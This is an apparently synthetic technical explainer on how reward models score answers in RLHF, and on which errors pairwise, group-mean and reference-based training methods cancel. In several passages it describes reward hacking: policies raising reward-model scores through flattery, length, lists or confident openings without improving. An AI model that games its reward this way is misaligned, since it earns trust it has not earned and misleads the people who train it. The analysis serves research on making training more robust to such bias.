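# Pairwise and rank-based reward signals and the shared bias of a reward model

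## Which errors a comparison can cancel

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants and image generators because human raters couldn't keep up with the number of answers produced during training. In most training runs, a single reward model scores every answer, so its faults affect all the scores. Many training methods therefore discard the scores and keep only which of two answers to a prompt scored higher, or how an answer ranks among several. They do this in the hope that an error common to all the answers will cancel, just as a scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows which of two suitcases weighs more.

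If a scale adds two kilos to every suitcase, comparing two suitcases cancels the error. The error remains if the scale adds two kilos only to suitcases with wheels and just one of the two has wheels. Reward models have both kinds of error.

### From human choices to a score

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first train a language model to imitate human-written answers. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which they choose, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The second stage uses choices because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, especially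 when tone or politeness matters.

In one comparison from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer. The record doesn't show how much better that answer is, or whether either answer is good in absolute terms.

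To get from such records to a score, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. They tie the numbers to the choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))]

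Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all the recorded pairs.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, notes that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no predicted preference. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add 3 to its score for every answer about cooking and subtract 2 for every answer about tax law without changing its training loss. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of how developers trained the ChatGLM assistant, concludes that a high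 reward does not reliably indicate a good answer unless one takes the prompt and the task into account.

In the third stage the language model itself becomes the thing under training. The field's word for it is the policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers to a prompt. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of answers that did well. The usual aim is to maximise the average of

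r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because of reward hacking: a policy that can go anywhere tends to find answers that raise the reward model's score without being any better. The exact solution of this problem does not change when the scores for a prompt all rise together, though practical algorithms differ in how much of that property they keep.

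### Scores, pairs and ranks

Absolute scoring gives each answer its own number, pairwise comparison judges two answers against each other, and ranking puts a whole set in order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies human feedback as relative (comparisons and rankings) or absolute (scalar ratings). Training signals can be classified the same way, but their type need not match that of the feedback. For example, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from relative feedback and produces absolute scores, which a training method can use directly or convert back into comparisons.

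Converting score differences to ranks loses information. If three answers score 8.1, 7.9 and 2.0, the differences show that the first two are close and the third is far behind, but the ranks 1, 2 and 3 do not. This loss can affect training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that two reward models can agree on the order of every pair of answers and still train different policies, because multiplying all scores by a factor has the same effect as dividing β by it.

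Comparing two separately assigned scores differs from asking a judge to look at two answers side by side. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both methods on 7,000 pairs, using the language model GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8 per cent of the pairs tied. When it saw both answers and had to name the better one or declare a tie, 3.9 per cent tied. With a set of reference labels taken as the truth, separate scoring captured 21.1 per cent of the possible gain over a random pick, and side-by-side comparison captured 61.2 per cent. Five hundred of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates both figures. The improvement is not evidence that the side-by-side format removed a bias, because it came mostly from resolving ties, which were common because GPT-5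 used only about twenty distinct values on the whole scale.

### The two parts of an error

What a comparison removes becomes plain once the error has two parts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that a judge gives as a sum, which for a single reward model reads

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x) + e(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the answer. The term b(x) is the prompt-level offset, an error that depends on the prompt alone and so adds the same amount to every candidate. The term e(x, y) is the response-dependent error, which differs from one candidate to another. Subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

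r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)] + [e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂)]

The comparison cancels the offset, whatever its size or cause, but it cancels response-dependent errors only to the extent that they are equal.

For example, two answers to a prompt might have true qualities of 2.0 and 1.0, and a reward model might add 3 to every answer's score for that prompt. It might also add 1.5 for a trait unrelated to quality, such as a stock opening phrase.

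| Which answers have the trait | Score of the better answer | Score of the worse answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Only the worse | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Only the better | 6.5 | 4.0 | +2.5 |

The offset alone badly inflates the scores but leaves the comparison exactly right. If only the worse answer has the trait, the order flips, and the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins falls from 73 per cent to 38. If both answers have it, the order is right again and the gap between the scores equals the true difference in quality. If only the better answer has it, the order is right, but partly because of the trait, and a method that uses the size of the gap will favour that answer two and a half times as strongly as it should.

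A reward model's errors reverse the order of two answers only when they favor the worse answer by more than the difference in quality. Suppose two answers deserve scores of 5.0 and 4.0, and the model gives the worse one a bonus of 0.8, raising it to 4.8. A method that uses only the order is unaffected, while one that uses the gap receives a fifth of the correct signal. This protection is strongest between answers of very different quality, where it matters least. When two good answers are nearly equal, a small bonus to the worse one is enough to reverse their order.

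In the row where both answers have the trait, the bonus acts as an offset. Afrin and Shihab build this into their definitions by requiring the response-dependent error to average zero over the candidates for a prompt, with b(x) absorbing any average. If half of the candidates have the trait, a bonus of 1.5 becomes an offset of 0.75 plus errors of +0.75 and −0.75. If all of them have it, the whole 1.5 is offset. The same bonus can therefore be harmless for one prompt and decisive for another, and determining which requires knowing the candidates as well as the reward model.

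### How large the two parts are

Offsets occur in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to score HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, and measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share between prompts was 34 to 64 per cent for the reward models and about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. The reward models' average scores therefore varied widely from prompt to prompt, even though the raters' average ratings were about the same for every prompt.

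Not all of the variation between prompts is error, because some prompts draw better answers than others. In Landesberg's main data, 5,000 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts, but so did 81 per cent of the variance in the reference labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the same on the older HelpSteer set, where about a quarter of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts. They subtracted from each score an estimate of its prompt's average, then kept the top 30 per cent of answers across all prompts. For all six reward models, the subtraction made the kept answers less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtraction removes both b(x) and the prompt's average quality. Both are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so removing them does no harm when choosing among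 those answers, but it does when choosing among answers to different prompts, for example in filtering a training set.

Much of the known response-dependent error consists of feature biases, which are errors tied to a recognisable trait of the answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite answers to amplify it and rewrite them again to remove it, which gave pairs that differed in little else. These pairs match the "only one has the trait" situation in the table. Four reward models and three language-model judges favoured the answer with the amplified trait in more than 60 per cent of cases, and their choices went against the human majority in 39.4 per cent.

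Not every such preference is an error. The reward models and the human annotators both preferred lists, and their choices differed on only about 15 per cent of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

The algebra that removes an offset also shows how a bonus of this kind gets into a reward model. Liu and colleagues consider the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula is then logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so only pairs in which one answer is a list and the other is not contribute to the weight for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples of the data used to train the four reward models and found that annotators had chosen the list in 65.5 per cent of such pairs. A Bradley–Terry model with no other feature would turn that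 into a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, for any list. It would do so whether the annotators liked the formatting or, say, the more careful answers in the data happened to use lists.

### Correlated errors, and an older law

Errors may also be partly common and partly particular, and then the useful quantity is their correlation. Let e₁ and e₂ now stand for the whole error on each of two candidates, before any common part has gone into b(x). Let each have variance σ² and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances less twice the covariance, and the covariance is ρσ², so

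Var(e₁ − e₂) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Correlation between a reward model's errors makes comparisons more accurate if it is even across the candidates. If each error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the difference between two errors has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 1, this variance is 2 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.4 when ρ = 0.8. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and the true gap in quality is 1, the comparison is wrong 24 per cent of the time in the first case, about 6 per cent in the second, and never when ρ = 1.

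This happens for the same reason that an offset cancels. Two errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 behave as if each were the sum of a common part with variance 0.8 and a private part with variance 0.2. Subtracting one error from the other cancels the common part and leaves the two private parts, whose variances add up to 0.4.

This correlation term is older than any computer. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, from nothing but people's choices between pairs. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next around some typical value. A companion paper of the same year, Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws*, gives the law as

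S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale of excellence. x₁₂ is the share of the observer's choices that went to the first specimen, converted to standard deviations of the normal curve. The two σs are the standard deviations of the impressions, and r is the correlation between the two deviations in a single judgment. When the two σs are equal, the quantity under the square root is 2σ²(1 − r), the variance just derived.

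Thurstone recognised that an observer's mood can make r positive. An observer in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens, so the effect of the mood cancels in the difference. He also described an opposing effect, contrast, in which one unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Contrast makes r negative, and the variance of the difference is then larger than it would be for unrelated errors. He thought contrast was slight for complex specimens such as handwriting, and he set r to zero for convenience. If the spreads are also equal, the root becomes 1.4142 times the common spread. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one in this simplest case gives the Bradley–Terry model.

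Thurstone's deviations are only partly analogous to a reward model's errors, because they come from an observer who changes from one occasion to the next, whereas a reward model ordinarily gives the same answer the same score every time. For a reward model, ρ describes how the errors on candidate answers to the same prompt correlate across prompts. Contrast in Thurstone's sense requires a judge that compares both items at once, so it can affect a pairwise judge but not a reward model that scores answers one by one.

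A high correlation can also do damage, and it is then correlation of another kind, in which some candidates share an error and others do not. Say that two of four answers to a prompt begin with the phrase that earns 1.5. Between those two the error cancels completely. Against either of the others it counts in full, and both of the favoured answers gain by it. More comparisons do not help, because an error of this sort does not scatter around zero: every comparison across the divide leans the same way. (The correlation between several *judges* who score one answer is a separate quantity, and there a high value is bad news, since averaging the judges then removes little.)

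### Two meanings of "shared bias"

When people say that a reward model has a shared bias, they may mean that it adds the same amount to every candidate's score or that it applies the same rule to every candidate. The case for comparison-based training is strong under the first meaning and weak under the second.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term feature map for a function φ(x, y) that assigns a number to some surface attribute of an answer, such as its length. If a reward model adds w points per unit of that attribute, the same w applies to every candidate, but comparing two answers still leaves an error of w · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]. For example, if the model adds half a point per hundred words, the error cancels between two answers of 300 words, but an answer of 500 words gets a one-point advantage over one of 300. The reward model repeats this mistake whenever it compares a long answer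 with a short one.

Length bias in real reward models is of this second sort. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a method that estimates how much a trait such as length contributes to a score and subtracts that amount, with no further training of the reward model. Across 33 reward models, it raised scores by an average of 3.11 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model ranks answers to the same prompt in the order people do. If length had added the same amount to every answer to a prompt, subtracting it could not have changed those rankings.

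## Training that ignores prompt-level offsets: pairwise policy gradients and group averages

Subtracting the score of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt removes any prompt-level offset before it can reach the policy. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces P3O, a training algorithm based on this subtraction. The offset cancels exactly in P3O, though the derivation also shows that even without the subtraction, the offset would do less harm than one might expect.

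### Rewards that differ only by a shift

Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends on the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + δ(x) for every prompt x and answer y

The Bradley–Terry formula ignores prompt-level shifts in reward, so even with unlimited preference data, developers can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by such shifts. They can choose one of these functions by convention, for example by requiring the average score to be zero, but the convention adds no information about quality.

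Wu and colleagues therefore want a training algorithm to be invariant, meaning that two equivalent reward functions should produce identical policy updates given the same prompts and answers.

### Deriving the pairwise gradient

For a single prompt, training tries to raise the policy's average score, the sum of π(y) r(y) over all answers. The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that this average rises fastest:

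∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Subtracting a constant c from every score therefore leaves the sum as it was. P3O takes c to be the policy's own average score, Σ π(y₂) r(y₂), which gives

∇J = Σ r(y₁) ∇π(y₁) − Σ Σ r(y₂) π(y₂) ∇π(y₁)

Multiplying the first term by Σ π(y₂), which equals 1, lets the two terms combine:

∇J = Σ Σ [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] π(y₂) ∇π(y₁)

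Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, this is the average of [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] ∇log π(y₁) over pairs of answers drawn independently from the policy. The labels 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so one can swap them and take the mean of the two versions:

∇J = ½ E{ [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] · [∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)] }

P3O samples two answers to a prompt and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the gap between their scores. Any prompt-level offset δ(x) cancels in this gap within each pair, so the update doesn't depend on it.

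A training run usually takes several steps on one batch of answers, so the policy soon differs slightly from the one that generated them. P3O corrects for this with importance ratios, π(y)/π_old(y), and clips its updates to keep them small. Neither method changes the difference in scores, so the updates remain invariant to prompt-level offsets.

### How an offset gets into PPO

Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network, the value function V, to estimate the score the policy will earn, given a prompt and the text written so far. PPO computes the advantage by comparing the actual score with this estimate, and the advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a choice. If every score for a prompt rises by δ, the advantages stay the same only if V also rises by δ. But V starts from the same initial values under either reward function and has to learn the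 offset from data, so PPO is not invariant to the offset, as Wu and colleagues prove.

PPO spreads the final score back over the tokens of an answer, multiplying by a factor λ for each step. With λ = 0.95 and an offset of 3 that V has not yet learned, the last token's advantage is too high by 3, the advantage ten tokens earlier by 1.8, and the one fifty tokens earlier by 0.23. Tokens that bring the end of the answer nearer therefore gain more. Until V learns the offset, this makes the error depend on answer length, even though the offset is the same for every answer.

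An unlearned offset can also affect PPO through clipping. PPO stops raising the probability of a choice with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds an upper limit, and stops lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below a lower limit. The offset can change the sign of the advantage, and so change which limit applies.

### The same cancellation in GRPO and DPO

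Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value function. It samples a group of G answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. An offset shifts every score and the mean by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the offset doesn't change. However, *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) shows that this division makes the weight on a pair of answers depend on the rest of the group.

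Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that subtracting the mean is a form of pairwise comparison. They leave out the division and subtract from each answer's reward the mean reward of the *other* answers in the group. The resulting gradient equals the average, over all pairs in the group, of the expression that P3O computes for one pair, so a group of four answers gives an average of six terms. Using the mean of the whole group instead multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the learning rate absorbs this constant.

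Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the problem of maximising reward minus β times the KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising constant, the sum of the numerators over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because there are far too many answers. Solving for the reward gives

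r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it has the form of an offset and drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that a computer can evaluate for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z):

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

*Follow the Winners* (2026) omits the Z(x) term from its reward formula. The omission is harmless when comparing answers to the same prompt but would be wrong anywhere else. Adding an offset δ to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies Z(x) by exp(δ/β) and doesn't change the best policy.

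The original form of DPO has no reward model, and so no reward-model offset. Wu and colleagues also ran an online version, in which a reward model labels fresh pairs, choosing the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so online DPO is also invariant to prompt-level offsets. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that if rewards are only 0 or 1 and nothing is clipped, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both sums over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and differ only in the positive weights they put on those pairs.

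Wu and colleagues tested P3O when PPO was the default, training models of one and six billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and answer questions. For a given distance from the starting model, P3O earned more reward than PPO. On the question-answering task, P3O's answers beat PPO's in 57.0 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. DPO roughly matched P3O on the reward model's scores, winning 49.5 per cent of comparisons between the two, but won only 45.4 per cent when GPT-4 judged. P3O's win over PPO is hard to attribute to invariance, because P3O also dropped the value network and treated the whole answer as a single action, and no run tested how adding an offset to the reward model affected PPO.

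### What the subtraction is worth

The derivation of P3O relied on changes in probability adding up to zero. In terms of log-probabilities, the same fact reads

E[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The offset b(x) contributes b(x) · E[∇log π(y | x)] to the expected gradient, and this term is also zero. So the offset doesn't affect the expected gradient even when a method multiplies each answer's raw score by ∇log π without comparing answers. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same algebra to show that a baseline, a number subtracted from every score, introduces no bias if it depends only on the prompt and the text so far. P3O's gradient equals the ordinary gradient on average because every step in its derivation is an equality.

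The difference is in the noise. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between answer A, which scores 10.2, and answer B, which scores 10.0. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A positive gradient estimate then pushes the policy toward A.

| What multiplies ∇log π | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
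|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw score | +5.10 | −5.00 | +0.05 | 5.05 |
| The score less 10.0 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| The score less 10.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

All three rows have the right average, but with raw scores it takes about 10,000 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. P3O's estimate from two sampled answers is 0.10 when they differ and zero when they are the same, which again averages 0.05. Comparing the answers keeps the variance low without needing to know that 10.1 is the right number to subtract, so there is no value function to fit.

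Subtracting a baseline does not correct an error that depends on the response. If the reward model gives B a bonus of 0.5 for a stock opening, B's score becomes 10.5 and the average gradient becomes −0.075. The choice of baseline doesn't change this average, because the same baseline is subtracted from both scores.

The zero-expectation argument assumes that the answers come from the current policy, or that importance ratios fully correct for the difference. Training systems often cap those ratios because a few very large ones would dominate the rest. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, the weighted average of ∇log π is generally not zero, so an offset changes the expected gradient and the subtraction looks more useful.

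When ratios are capped, the offset can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose A and B were sampled from the fifty-fifty policy, but the current policy chooses A 80 per cent of the time. The ratios are then 1.6 and 0.4, and ∇log π is +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The correct gradient is +0.032. If the system caps ratios at 1.2, the raw scores give an average gradient of −0.376, which pushes the policy towards the worse answer. Subtracting the mean score of 10.1 first gives +0.028. Han and Hu add that when a system caps each token's ratio separately, as many do, the group mean still removes the offset but leaves a different bias. They correct this by also centring the ∇log π terms.

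Equal average updates at one step also don't imply equal training runs. In the first row of the table, either draw makes the sampled answer more likely, so a large positive offset without a baseline drives the policy to concentrate on whatever it samples early. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes this behaviour and shows that two baselines with the same variance can lead to visibly different learning curves. It also constructs a three-choice problem for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step. There, the variance-minimising baseline can lead the policy to settle on a suboptimal choice, while a higher-variance baseline guarantees the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that the usual baseline helps natural policy gradient by making its updates less aggressive, and that the variance is unbounded with or without that baseline.

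Researchers disagree about whether the group mean is a particularly good baseline. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the group grows, the error of the GRPO-type gradient approaches that of a method with access to the true value function. They also prove that, if an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its ∇log π, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better in the limit. Han and Hu doubt that this condition holds, because longer answers have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward. The best constant to subtract is therefore an average that gives more weight to answers with large gradients, which may be far from the plain mean.

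### Thresholds and filters

An offset causes problems when someone compares scores across prompts. Wu and colleagues warn against this because, for any two answers to different prompts, one can choose an offset δ that reverses their order without changing any prediction about human choices. The clearest example is filtering a training set by score, where the large variation between prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured determines much of what is kept.

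Applying a threshold to scores can make a method sensitive to offsets that it would otherwise cancel. Suppose a developer turns scores into pass or fail at 5.0 and then subtracts the group mean. Answers with scores of 5.5 and 4.5 become 1 and 0, and training learns from the difference. If an offset adds 3 to both scores, both answers pass, the group mean is 1, and both advantages are 0. Subtracting the mean can't recover the difference between the answers because the threshold has already removed it.

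### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Pass-or-fail rewards are standard for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but the checkers make mistakes. Some reject a correct fraction because it is written in an unexpected form, and some language-model judges accept a wrong solution because it opens with a confident phrase.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model these mistakes as random flips. A wrong answer passes with probability ρ⁺, a correct answer fails with probability ρ⁻, and both rates are the same for every answer to a prompt. If the true reward r* is 0 or 1, the expected observed reward is

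E[r̃] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*

On average, the noisy reward is the true reward scaled by a factor and shifted by ρ⁺. Subtracting the group mean removes this offset but not the scale factor. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the scale factor multiplies the gradient of Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the expected gradient shrinks but keeps its direction.

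Their correction replaces each observed reward r̃ with (r̃ − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), whose expected value is the true reward. To estimate ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, they set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. They then trained two small language models with Dr. GRPO, using three existing reward models whose scores they had converted to pass or fail. In the table below, the first two rows are for grade-school mathematics and the last is for programming. The last two columns give percentage accuracy without and with the correction.

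| Reward model | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Scale factor | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

All six figures improve, but the reason is less clear than the theory suggests. The experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts, so once the group mean has removed ρ⁺, the correction just multiplies every advantage by the same number, about 1.7 for AceMath. Dividing the KL penalty's β by 1.7 and raising the learning rate to match would have the same effect. In tests with artificial flips at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0 per cent, against 65.7 per cent for a run with perfect rewards. A method that only restored the clean signal should not outperform that run.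 El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a better balance between reward and penalty would also fit the result.

Their runs with full GRPO give an idea of the noise. As they note, dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling, so the correction alone should not change the advantages. Yet with the first reward model, Qwen3-0.6B finished at 76.5 per cent without the correction and 72.8 per cent with it. They read the drop as evidence that GRPO needs a further adjustment to its standard deviation. If the advantages were identical, the 3.7-point drop is run-to-run variation, and four of the six gains in the table are smaller than that.

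The table also contains a hint that fixed error rates miss something. By the formula, AceMath passes on more of the true signal than the Llama-based reward model, 0.59 against 0.46. Both language models nonetheless learned less from it, with and without the correction. One explanation is that its mistakes depend on more than whether the answer is right. If wrong answers with a confident opening pass half the time and other wrong answers never do, the opening earns an expected reward of 0.5 among wrong answers, and neither the group mean nor a single pair of rates will take that away. (The measured rates may also be off, since they come from deliberately spoiled answers and a policy makes mistakes of its own kind.)

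### An error that the group mean adds

The group mean removes some errors, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that it also introduces one, even when every reward is correct.

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. The true advantage of a correct answer is 1 − p, but GRPO estimates p from the share of correct answers in the group. Averaged over all groups, this estimate is right. But when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues therefore consider only mixed groups, where the estimate is on average too high for hard prompts (p below one half) and too low for easy ones.

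When the probability p of a correct answer is 0.1 and groups have eight answers, about 43 per cent of groups are entirely wrong and drop out. In the mixed groups, 17.6 per cent of answers are correct on average, instead of 10. A correct answer therefore gets an average advantage of 0.79 when its true advantage is 0.90. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, a wrong answer gets −0.79 on average when its true advantage is −0.90. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, which is always too high when p is below that. Similarly, its mean is always too low when p is above 0.875. Larger groups reduce the error, but dividing by the standard deviation does not eliminate it.

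In expectation, GRPO does not neglect hard prompts, at least for methods that only subtract the mean, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it does. Each correct answer in a mixed group gets too little weight, but mixed groups also contain more correct answers than the policy usually produces. For p = 0.1, the two effects together make the average gradient from mixed groups about 1.5 times the true one. Counting the uniform groups as zeros brings the average down to 7/8 of the true gradient, which is the (G − 1)/G from before and is the same for every prompt. If a training system discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones, hard prompts get more weight than they otherwise would.

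HA-DW, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, compares the share of correct answers in a group with a running average over earlier batches. On prompts that look harder than average, it strengthens the advantages of correct answers and weakens those of wrong ones. On easier prompts it does the opposite. HA-DW raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6 to 52.5 per cent for the 8B version. Given the arithmetic above, the gain may come from putting more weight on rare successes, whether or not the original weights were biased.

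Because HA-DW compares prompts with one another, it also lets prompt-level offsets affect training again. If a checker passes too many wrong answers on one type of problem, the group mean removes that shift from the advantages, but the shift still makes those problems look easy, so HA-DW weakens the reward for solving them.

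## Comparing each answer with a reference answer

P3O and GRPO compare a candidate answer with other answers that the policy has just generated. Other methods compare it with a reference answer, usually one that the language model generated before reinforcement learning began. The reward is the candidate's margin over the reference, r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), or a function of that margin. The prompt-level offset is in both scores, so it cancels.

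### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the plain margin. Before training, the starting model writes up to five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. During PPO training, the reward for a new answer is its score minus the mean of those scores.

They tested this on models built from Llama 7B. UltraRM, a reward model not used in training, scored the new model's answers higher than those of ordinary PPO in 54.4 per cent of cases on general dialogue and 51.8 per cent on safety prompts. With one stored answer per prompt instead of five, the figure for general dialogue was 49.2 per cent, which is no gain over ordinary PPO.

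Shen and colleagues explain the benefit by proving that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the average margin is proportional to 1 − c₀ − c₁. Here c₀ is the share of a prompt's bad answers that the reward model passes, and c₁ is the share of its good answers that the model fails. They conclude that the method gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for noisy rewards has the same factor without subtracting a reference reward, so the subtraction removes only the shift c₀. The proof also assumes that the errors on the two answers are independent given their true quality, which rules out most feature biases.

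Subtraction alone is unlikely to bring a large gain, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the margin by a running factor, the mean raw score divided by the mean margin. This factor can be large at the start, when the policy is still the starting model and the mean margin is close to zero. Multiplying the reward by a large factor has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty, which may account for some of the improvement.

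### From a margin to a win probability

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, put the margin through a curve before training on it:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Their reason is that Bradley–Terry scores have no diminishing returns. Suppose one answer beats a good reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. A person would hardly notice the difference. But with raw scores and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about 10, compared with before training. With the log-sigmoid, it multiplies it by 1.01.

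A curve like this needs a reference for each prompt, because adding 6 to all the scores for a prompt makes no difference with a straight line but moves every answer onto the flat part of a sigmoid. In an ablation, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that centring alone changed nothing, the log-sigmoid alone made the model worse, and only the combination helped. Policies trained on raw scores also learn to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a doctor or lawyer. The combination reduced both habits but didn't eliminate them.

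Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, drop the logarithm. They call their method Preference as Reward (PAR):

r_PAR(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m)), summed over M reference answers

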